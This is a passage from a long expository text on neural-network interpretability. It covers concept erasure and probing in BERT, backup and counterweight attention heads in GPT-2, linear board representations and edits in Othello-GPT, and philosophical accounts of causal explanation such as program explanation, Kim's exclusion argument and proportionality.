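With INLP, removing random directions now did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those two tests gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. With the other methods, removing the targeted directions did more harm for all three. The evidence that BERT uses these properties is therefore stronger than it was in 2020, but the effects are much smaller. Their size is also uncertain, because mean projection and LEACE removed the same number of directions, yet their effects differed by a factor of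 about two on dependency labels and coarse part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary tests because they could not get the data.

LEACE removes linear information exactly. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, look for the smallest change to the activations that leaves them with zero covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, this means that both groups end up with the same average activation. The formula, in the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is

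h′ = h − Σ^½ P (Σ^½)⁺ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, rescales it so that all directions have equal variance, and uses P to pick out the part that varies with the concept. It then undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the activation. Afterwards, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations.

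This guarantee doesn't cover non-linear readers. Suppose an activation is 0 for singular subjects, and either −1 or 1, equally often, for plural ones. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the activation unchanged, but squaring it gives 0 for singular and 1 for plural. Most of BERT's later layers could in principle do something similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each group that the task defines. If plural subjects raised an activation in present-tense sentences and lowered it in past-tense ones, the two effects could cancel in the overall averages, but a reader with access to the tense could still recover the number.

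In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how far interventions fall short on completeness, which is how thoroughly they change the target property, and selectivity, which is how little they change other properties. In test sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property is the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap. The researchers check each intervention with fresh probes, trained on separate data in which the two properties vary independently.

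When the aim is to remove a property with k values, a fresh probe should find all the values equally likely afterwards. The two scores are

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ(target after, uniform)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other after, other before)/m

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest shift possible. If a fresh probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after removal, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either of them is low.

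In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep trains the same classifiers but moves the activation across each boundary instead of flattening it, so that a singular subject looks plural. It scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. With most settings, it also reduced BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.6% to nearly zero.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the aim of the intervention. Plural subjects are common in English, but no sentence has a subject without number, so nobody knows what an activation without number should look like. The fresh probes were not trained on such activations, and INLP's low completeness may partly reflect that rather than leftover information. BERT did not encounter them in training either, so a drop in its accuracy is harder to interpret.

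AlterRep's success in the last layer should also be interpreted cautiously. The activations at the gap must determine the verb's form by then, so a probe for the subject's number may in effect be detecting which verb BERT will predict. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. Non-linear methods did better in earlier layers, and no method was reliable in all layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to newer models, including Llama-3-8B.

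### When removing a cause changes nothing

Even complete and selective removal of the information can leave the model's output unchanged. The model may not have used the information, but there are other possible explanations.

*Much Easier Said Than Done*, a 2022 study of four image classifiers, reports null results of this kind. Linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important. These units respond strongly to some classes of image and weakly to others. When the researchers disabled them, accuracy fell only slightly, and only in some cases. When they disabled groups of units, selectivity combined with average activity better predicted the damage. The researchers think probes are somewhat useful because the units that probes pick out overlap with those that matter.

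Part of the explanation may be that overall accuracy is too crude a measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that disabling a unit selective for beds greatly damaged recognition of bed-related classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises another possibility, that other units do the same job. Testing one unit at a time would then miss every unit that does that job.

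Redundancy of this sort can mislead even a perfect experiment. Suppose a component a produces some output, and a backup b switches on only if a is off:

b = not a

output = a or b

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | on | off | on |
| a removed | off | on | on |
| a removed, b held off | off | off | off |

In the actual run, a produced the output and b did nothing. Removing a does not change the output, just as changing the idle pair unit did not change it in the three-unit network. The two cases differ in the last row of the table, where removing a while holding b at its value from the actual run makes the output disappear. No similar intervention on the pair unit changes the output.

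Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, made this test part of a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event on a particular occasion. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's revised version from 2015 to neural networks. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

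- X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
- There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they had kept their actual values and X had been different, the outcome would not have occurred.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a cause more briefly as something without which the effect would not have happened, given some suitable further fact. In the example, that fact is that b was off.

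Without the restriction to actual values, b would seem to be a cause too, because an experimenter could hold a off, and the output would then depend on b. But a was actually on, and b contributed nothing.

Philosophers call this pattern preemption, and Lewis's two assassins are another example. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs it with overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough on its own. Suppose that a and b are both on, and that either alone would produce the output. Removing a doesn't change the output, even with b held at its actual value, because b was on. Only removing both stops the output. Halpern's definition therefore counts the pair as the cause and each component as part of it.

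In practice, it is hard to know what to hold fixed. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes the natural approach to preemption as asking whether the effect would depend on the cause if one could ignore the backup process. To apply this approach to a large network, researchers must first find the backup process.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, help write the right name to the output. Researchers call these heads name movers and have also documented eight backup name movers, which contribute more when the first three are missing.

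Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much higher GPT-2 scores the right name than the wrong one. Removing the three name mover heads reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Without compensation from the backup heads, removing the name movers therefore lowered the margin by about 0.85 rather than 0.28.

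This is in effect Halpern's test, but it measures a margin instead of an all-or-nothing outcome. It shows that the name movers mattered about three times as much as simple removal suggested. GPT-2's margin in favour of "Mary" was still about 1.7, so other components must also have supported the answer or compensated for the loss.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the model is intact. Both can have the same activations, the same local effect on the output and no effect when removed alone. They therefore measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Freezing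 the eight heads that it ranked highest caused a further loss of 0.90, more than freezing the eight documented backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many "backup" components act as counterweights, which push against another component the whole time and push less when it weakens, rather than switching on to compensate. The word "backup" may therefore give the wrong idea of how compensation works.

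For example, suppose that unit a adds 5 to the margin for an answer, a later unit b subtracts 0.4 for every 1 that a adds, and the rest of the model adds 1. The margin is 1 + 5 − 2 = 4. Removing a also changes b's contribution from −2 to 0, so the margin falls only to 1. Someone who saw this change might think that b had started to compensate for the loss of a, though b followed the same rule throughout. Removing a while holding b at −2 lowers the margin to −1, a drop equal to the 5 that a adds directly.

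Ahmad and colleagues tested this on a task like the "Lyon is in Spain" example, in which four language models judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its true or false counterpart, and measured how the contributions of other units changed. They write this as

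E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 at the counterpart's value. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 units they could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted most of the variation at intermediate settings that the researchers had not used to fit them.

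In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers are removed. But the other three heads did not follow the line, and the larger models did only one task, which had a one-word answer, so true switches may exist elsewhere. On either view, removing a component alone can understate what it did, but the two views differ on what the compensating component was doing in the normal run.

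Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the amount of information removed by common ablations varies from prompt to prompt. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average value, corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so averaging results over many prompts mixes weak interventions with very strong ones.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without accounting for its known problems. One problem is that it misses redundant causes. According to Mueller, removing components one at a time will find the head that normally performs a function but not its backup. This is true of GPT-2's name movers because their backups compensate only partly. If a backup compensated fully, as in the "a or b" example, this method would miss both heads.

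Overdetermination could arise where a neuron's response levels off. If either of two inputs can bring the neuron close to its maximum, removing one barely changes its response. But Mueller knows of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components are each sufficient in this way. Contributions in these networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, and activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, amnesic probing tests the effect of removing information, while copying activations from another input tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. However, activating a component may produce the behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use.

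Mueller leaves open how far these problems affect methods that erase a concept from a whole layer. For BERT, the answer seems to depend on the layer. INLP removes every linear direction it can find, so it handles redundancy within a layer better than removing single units does. After the last layer, no further layers can compensate for the removal. The null result for phrase boundaries is therefore fairly good evidence that BERT's final step doesn't need them when the word is visible. A null result from an early layer would be much weaker evidence, given how well later layers recovered the part of speech.

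The other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. Mueller uses a well-known example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been fine without it. Lewis's account counts anything linked by a chain of dependence as a cause, so it implies that the boulder caused the survival. Halpern's definition implies that it did not, since removing the boulder never leads to the hiker's death, whether or not one holds the ducking fixed.

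Mueller expects such broken chains to be common in neural networks, where many routes usually connect an early component to a later one. Dependence is more likely to carry along the whole chain if every route passes through a single bottleneck, but individual neurons and attention heads are rarely bottlenecks.

A researcher who keeps only the components that affect the final output may miss how the network builds its intermediate features. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had found a feature in its fourth layer that helps continue numbered lists, but had not found what produced it. Mueller searched for components that affected this feature, rather than the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Similarly, grammatical information in an early layer of BERT might shape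 a later feature without changing which word BERT predicts. To test this, researchers would have to measure how removing this information changes the later feature.

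## Editing the board inside a network that plays Othello

Amnesic probing removes information from a network and checks whether the output gets worse. A more demanding test replaces the information with something false and checks whether the output changes to match. AlterRep did this for grammatical number, but BERT had only two verb forms to choose between. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a network that predicts moves in Othello. Changing one disc can make several moves legal or illegal, and the rules determine which.

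### A network that receives only moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, suppose it is Black's turn and, along a diagonal, C0 is empty, D1 has a white disc and E2 has a black one. Black can play on C0 because the white disc on D1 would then lie between two black ones.

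Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. It takes a list of the squares played so far and outputs a probability for each possible next move. It never receives the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

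They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes, which have a small hidden layer of their own, did much better:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. In the seventh layer, these probes mislabelled 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network they mislabelled about 26%, so the lower error rate depended on something the network had learned.

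Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) that a powerful enough non-linear probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and then work out the board on its own.

### Changing a disc during the computation

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues took unfinished games and changed one square of the decoded board, for instance from black to white. They altered the activations until the probe reported the new board, by repeating the step

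h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the activations, whereas this procedure adjusts the activations to fit the probe. The researchers edited five layers in turn, because later layers also draw on information that a single edit leaves untouched. In one case they show, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

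If the edited board had N legal moves, the test took the network's N most probable moves and counted the legal moves missing from them plus the illegal moves among them. It covered 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot.

| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

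Every illegal move among the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the network got the whole set of moves right on at least 94% of the reachable boards. For the unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97%.

The unreachable boards rule out one explanation of the result in which the network does not represent a board. When the edited board is reachable, the edit might make the activations resemble those from another game, and the network might have learned which moves tend to follow games of that kind. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network could not have learned such patterns for it. However, the legality of a move depends only on the lines that run through its square, and an unreachable board can consist mostly of lines that occurred in training games. The result is therefore good evidence that the network computes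 moves from the states of squares, but weaker evidence that it treats the board as a whole.

Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent can push a network far from its normal operation. He still considered the result very strong evidence, because the network had to do a non-trivial computation to turn the edited board into the right moves.

When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board but the network's predictions did not adapt to it, apparently because too little computation remained. A probe can therefore still decode the board in layers where the network has largely finished using it.

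Editing one disc at a time can also miss causes. Some moves trap discs along two lines at once, so breaking one line leaves the move legal. This is the kind of overdetermination described in the last section, but here it comes from the rules of the game rather than a backup component.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda found that the network does store the board linearly, but by who owns each disc rather than by its colour. He had noticed a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to follow different rules on alternate turns. On Black's turns it responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on White's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases C0 was empty, D1 belonged to the opponent, and E2 belonged to the player about to move, which is the pattern that made C0 legal in the example above.

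In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes to label squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. The probes' best accuracy in any layer was 99.6%. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%.

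A disc's colour follows from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour is the product t × m, with 1 for black and −1 for white.

| Player to move | Disc is | t | m | t × m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | black |
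| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | 1 | black |

No linear read-out of t and m can recover the colour in all four rows. Such a read-out has the form at + bm + k, and it would have to be positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white ones. But its values in each pair of rows add up to 2k, so k would have to be both positive and negative. On Black's turns alone, a linear read-out works because t is always 1 and the colour is m. Nanda accordingly found that a linear probe trained on only one player's turns was almost perfect, and that it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if he reversed its answers.

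A non-linear probe can combine the two properties itself. For example, ReLU(t + m − 1) + ReLU(−t − m − 1) equals 1 in both black rows and 0 in both white ones. Nanda suspects that the original probes learned something like this, which would mean they performed a final step that the network does not.

If the network had also stored colour as a direction, alongside ownership and turn, a linear probe would have found it. The linear probes' score of 75% is weak evidence that the network stored colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports that knowing where the discs are, without their colours, is enough to explain that score.

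The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer, instead of running gradient descent through a probe. Their edits averaged 0.10 errors for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for removing a disc, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the non-linear method and about 2.7 with no edit.

Later work has reproduced the main findings in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including a variant in which trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every game. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well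 as that game's own probe.

### Many local rules

These edits show that the network's predictions depend on its board, but not how it computes that board or uses it to predict moves. It might run something like a general procedure for Othello, or it might rely on many small rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues for small rules. One of them applies when a player has just put a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The network then shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. The rule applies regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. Other rules correct these errors, but only in later layers.

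Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and in layers 4 to 6 the researchers found neurons that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Disabling one of these neurons usually had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, here about the squares and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The trees used only the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" for the squares, so their success does not show that ownership describes the neurons better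 than colour does. The neuron that responded to different colours depending on whose turn it was is better evidence for that.

To test the rules causally, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that each make the same move legal and disabled the neurons that respond to one of them. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern, but in only 8% of positions with the other one. The neurons therefore seem to do roughly what their rules describe. But in about two thirds of positions with the targeted pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so they infer that other mechanisms also contribute.

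Whether a collection of rules like this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how it is described. One reader of the 2024 report replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks once compiled. The finding still suggests explaining a single prediction by citing the few squares in a line and the neurons that respond to them, rather than the whole board.

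The network doesn't use every square on every turn, so whether it uses a square's "mine" direction can change from one turn to the next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that do not. Probes could read both kinds, but they read the irrelevant squares less well. The paper found that pressure to predict the very next move helped create the features for relevant squares but had no clear effect on those for irrelevant ones. The features for irrelevant squares came from other sources, such as the need to predict later moves and the network's use of the same weights on every turn.

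*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found a similar bias towards what matters for the next move. When the researchers retrained a move-predicting network to output the board, it often gave a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one.

Late in the game, the network may partly bypass its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules that don't need the whole board may be enough. Yet editing the internal board after move 30 still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may compute a rough set of legal moves first and then refine it using the board.

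These results all come from networks trained on random games. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That network could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board, so the board alone cannot explain its predictions. Cao and colleagues also show that linear probes on the random-game network can tell legal moves from illegal ones, but leave open whether the network uses that information.

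### Explaining a prediction by a square's colour

Suppose Othello-GPT gives C0 a high probability in the position described earlier, where Black is to move, D1 is white, E2 is black, and no other line makes C0 legal. Under the rules of the game, C0 is legal because E2 is black. It is less clear whether E2's colour also causally explains the network's prediction, since the network seems to represent E2 as "mine" rather than black, and colour is derived from ownership and turn.

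There are good reasons to say that E2's colour explains the network's prediction. On this turn, a black disc on E2 is "mine". If the disc had been white with Black still to move, it would have been "yours", and the probability of C0 would have fallen. The explanation therefore lets us correctly answer a what-if question, as Woodward requires. The edits by Li and colleagues tested claims of this form, because their probes used the labels black and white. Colour also differs from the idle pair unit in the three-unit network, because changing a disc's colour requires changing either its owner or whose turn it is, and both affect the prediction.

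The main reason against explaining the move by colour is that no later step is known to respond to colour. If D1 were black, E2 were white and White were to move, both colours would be reversed, but C0 would still be legal and the neuron Nanda found would still respond. If E2 stayed black and D1 white but White were to move, this line would no longer make C0 legal. The effect therefore depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. Someone who learned only that the network favoured C0 because E2 was black would wrongly expect a black disc there to have the same effect on White's turns.

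A defender of the colour explanation can reply that they are taking for granted whose turn it is, just as people who say that a match lit because someone struck it take the oxygen for granted. This seems right for a single prediction, but "mine" still explains the network's behaviour in general better, because one rule then covers both players' turns.

Being derived, however, is not enough to rule colour out of a causal explanation. The score along the "mine" direction is also derived, as a weighted sum of 512 activations, and it may reflect a deeper structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that combines one vector for each square with one vector for each of the three states. This more compact probe almost exactly reproduces the 192 separate directions that linear probes use, three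 for each square. Edits based on it also left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. If derived properties could not be part of a causal explanation, "mine" might be ruled out along with "black". Theories of program explanation and proportionality offer other ways to decide which derived properties belong in one.

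## The square peg: explaining by properties that do no causal work themselves

A square peg will not pass through a round hole whose diameter equals the peg's side. If the side is 10 centimetres, the peg measures about 14.1 centimetres from corner to corner, so its corners overlap the rim at every rotation. We could explain the failure by saying that the peg is square, or by saying that on this attempt a particular corner hit the rim and neither gave way. The squareness seems to be the better explanation, even though the corner hitting the rim seems to be all that caused the failure.

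The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used this example in 1990 to argue that a property can belong in a causal explanation without itself producing the effect. Their argument bears on decoded features because the score w·h and the colour "black" in the Othello network are derived properties, like squareness.

### Four assumptions that leave only physics

Jackson and Pettit start from four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable by itself:

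- A causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property.
- A property is causally relevant if it is efficacious, meaning that the effect occurs at least partly in virtue of it.
- A property F is not efficacious if there is a different property G such that F could be efficacious only if G were, F does not help to bring G about, and F and G do not join forces as two people do when they push a car.
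- A property is causally relevant only if it is efficacious.

Let F be the peg's squareness and G the hardness of the corner that hit the rim. The squareness could stop the peg only if the corner resisted. The squareness didn't make the corner hard, and it didn't add any force of its own. It is therefore not efficacious by the test for F and G. If only efficacious properties are causally relevant, squareness cannot be part of a causal explanation.

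The same argument applies to the corner's hardness. The corner resists because of the bonds between its molecules, and the bonds hold because of the properties of electrons and nuclei. At each step, the more basic property replaces the one above it as the cause. Only the properties of basic physics would then be causes, so biology, psychology and economics could not give causal explanations.

The assumptions have the same result for a neural network. The score w·h is a weighted sum of activations, but each activation is itself a number that a chip stores in the states of many transistors and could have stored elsewhere or in another format. If being derived disqualifies the score as a cause, it disqualifies every activation as well. Anyone who accepts causal explanations in terms of neurons has therefore already rejected one of the four assumptions.

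### Programming for an effect

Jackson and Pettit give up the assumption that only efficacious properties are causally relevant. The peg's squareness guarantees that some corner will overlap the rim of the hole, and if the peg is rigid, an overlapping corner is enough to stop it. They say the squareness "programs for" the peg's failure to go in, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that a machine does a certain thing while the electronics produce the behaviour. In general, a property programs for an effect if its presence ensures that some efficacious property is present to produce it.

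A program explanation can contain information that a more detailed one lacks. Someone who hears that the peg is square won't expect it to go through after an eighth of a turn, but someone who hears only which corner hit the rim might.

Jackson and Pettit also distinguish efficacy from instrumental effectiveness. A property is instrumentally effective if bringing it about is a way of bringing about the effect. A carpenter can keep a peg from going through the hole by making it square. But this also creates the corners, so its success doesn't show that squareness itself is efficacious.

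The same is true of steering. Suppose a researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations and the model starts to answer "False". The direction is then an effective way to change the answer, but adding it also changed the individual activations, and those changes alone may have caused the new answer.

Pettit later gave three conditions for programming, which *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) quotes. An instance of the higher-level property must non-causally involve some lower-level properties or other. Those properties, or most of them, must be of a kind that generally produces the effect in the circumstances. The ones present on the actual occasion must have produced it. For example, an eraser bends because it is elastic. Its elasticity involves some molecular structure or other, structures of that kind generally let things bend, and this eraser's structure did so here. The conditions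 don't specify the level of the causally efficacious properties, so we can apply them to a network without deciding whether activations are efficacious or only transistors are.

*Beyond Program Explanation* mainly objects that Pettit does not explain how a higher-level property "ensures" anything. When a computer runs a program, the program seems to cause electrical changes, but Pettit's ensuring is not supposed to be causal. If the higher-level and lower-level properties have separate instances, it is hard to see how one could ensure the other without causing it. The peg example doesn't help much, because a peg can be square without having hard corners. A square peg made of soft clay might squeeze through the hole.

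Decoded features are easier to defend on this point than minds or pegs. A score above a threshold just means that the activations have one of the many combinations of values that add up to more than the threshold. Arithmetic therefore guarantees that one of those combinations is present, without any further cause.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is best known for a similar argument about the mind. Let M be a mental property, such as intending to raise an arm, and let P be the neural property on which it supervenes. To say that M supervenes on P is to say that M cannot change unless something at the neural level changes. Let P* be the physical effect, the arm's movement. Kim's argument then runs as follows:

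1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so P* has one, presumably P.
2. M is not identical to P.
3. Physical effects do not routinely have two sufficient causes at once.
4. So M does not cause P*.

Two assassins who fire at the same moment can each be a sufficient cause of a death, but they act independently, unlike a mental property M and its physical base P. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* quotes Kim's complaint that M would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains".

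If M is the score, P the activations and P* the model's answer, the argument implies that the score did not cause the answer. The premise about sufficient causes is especially well supported here, because once all the activations at a layer are set, the remaining operations determine the probability of every possible answer.

On the program explanation account, Kim is right that M is not efficacious, but this does not make M causally irrelevant. *Beyond Program Explanation* tries to concede less to Kim by treating a mental event and its underlying physical event as one event with two kinds of property. On that view, the activations' lying far along w is the same event as their having the values they have, so the two do not compete as causes. The properties still compete, though, because one can ask in virtue of which of them the event had its effect.

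Kim also allowed for supervenient causation, in which M counts as a cause because it supervenes on something that is one. In *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, Demeter (2002) argues that philosophers on both sides have wrongly conflated supervenient causation with program explanation. Program explanation is more useful for decoded features because it is harder to satisfy. For example, an activation may well be a cause of the model's answer, and the property of having an even third decimal digit supervenes on that activation. But most activations with an even third decimal digit would not lead to that answer, so this property does not program for it.

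### Red, scarlet and making a difference

Other philosophers think that Kim's argument picks out the wrong cause. In Stephen Yablo's example, as *Proportionality* (2021) tells it, a pigeon called Sophie has been trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and its redness supervenes on its being scarlet, so Kim's reasoning would make scarlet the cause. Yablo thinks it is at least better to say that red caused the peck, and he also defends the stronger claim that red caused it and scarlet did not. Scarlet is too specific, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Red fits the effect better, so Yablo calls it the more proportional cause.

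List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a definition. F makes a difference to G if two things hold:

- In all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present.
- In all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

They illustrate it with a drug that patients take in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 milligrams, and which cures them at 150 or more. A patient takes 150 and recovers. Taking at least 150 made the difference. "More than 50" is too broad, because 100 would have failed, and "exactly 150" is too narrow, because 200 would also have worked.

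A probe's threshold works the same way. The two-activation falsehood probe described earlier computed the score 0.5h₁ − 2h₂ and returned "false" when the score was above −1. Suppose the later layers also make the model answer "False" exactly when this score is above −1.

| Activations | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the actual run | −0.5 | "False" |
| (7, 2) | −0.5 | "False" |
| (3.2, 1) | −0.4 | "False" |
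| (3, 2) | −2.5 | "True" |

The fact that the score was above −1 made the difference, although it is a derived property. The exact activations (3, 1) did not, because (3.2, 1) would have led to the same answer. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, since the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim's argument implies.

The higher-level property is not always the cause. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson would make the difference, rather than its being red. List and Menzies also prove that properties at both levels can be causes at once, when the higher-level property makes a difference but the effect would disappear if that property were realised even slightly differently. They conclude that analysing the concept of causation cannot settle which properties are causes, because the answer varies from system to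 system. For a decoded feature, the question therefore has to be tested by experiment. A researcher can change the activations while keeping the score the same, as in the move from (3, 1) to (7, 2), and see whether the model's answer stays the same.

List and Menzies' main example is a decoding study. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, which can be the same for very different sequences of firing. List and Menzies argue that the monkey's intention made the difference to its reach and the exact sequence did not, since another sequence that encoded the same intention would have led to the same reach. This is plausible,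 but it is an assumption about what later stages of the brain respond to, and decoding accuracy is no evidence for it.

Kim could reply that by causation he means something other than making a difference. List and Menzies report that he means production, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence, but they find this notion too unclear to be useful. If production means only that the effect reliably follows the cause, then even the birth control pills in the earlier example produce the man's not getting pregnant.

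In a neural network, production is perhaps less obscure, because we can list every multiplication and addition that leads to the output. By that standard, the score w·h often produces nothing, since later operations use the individual activations as inputs. But sometimes a neuron in the next layer has input weights that match w. The network then computes w·h as a step towards the output, and even someone who insists that causes must produce their effects could accept the result as a cause.

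### Changing a score that other variables fix

Baumgartner argues that Woodward's original definitions rule out higher-level causes, even though interventionism seems to support them. An intervention on a higher-level property M has to leave the other causes of P* alone. One of those causes is P, the lower-level property that M depends on, and nobody can change M without changing P. So no intervention on M is possible, and under these definitions M does not cause P*. The same argument would rule out the probe's score, w·h, as a cause of an answer, because nobody can change the score while every number in h stays the same.

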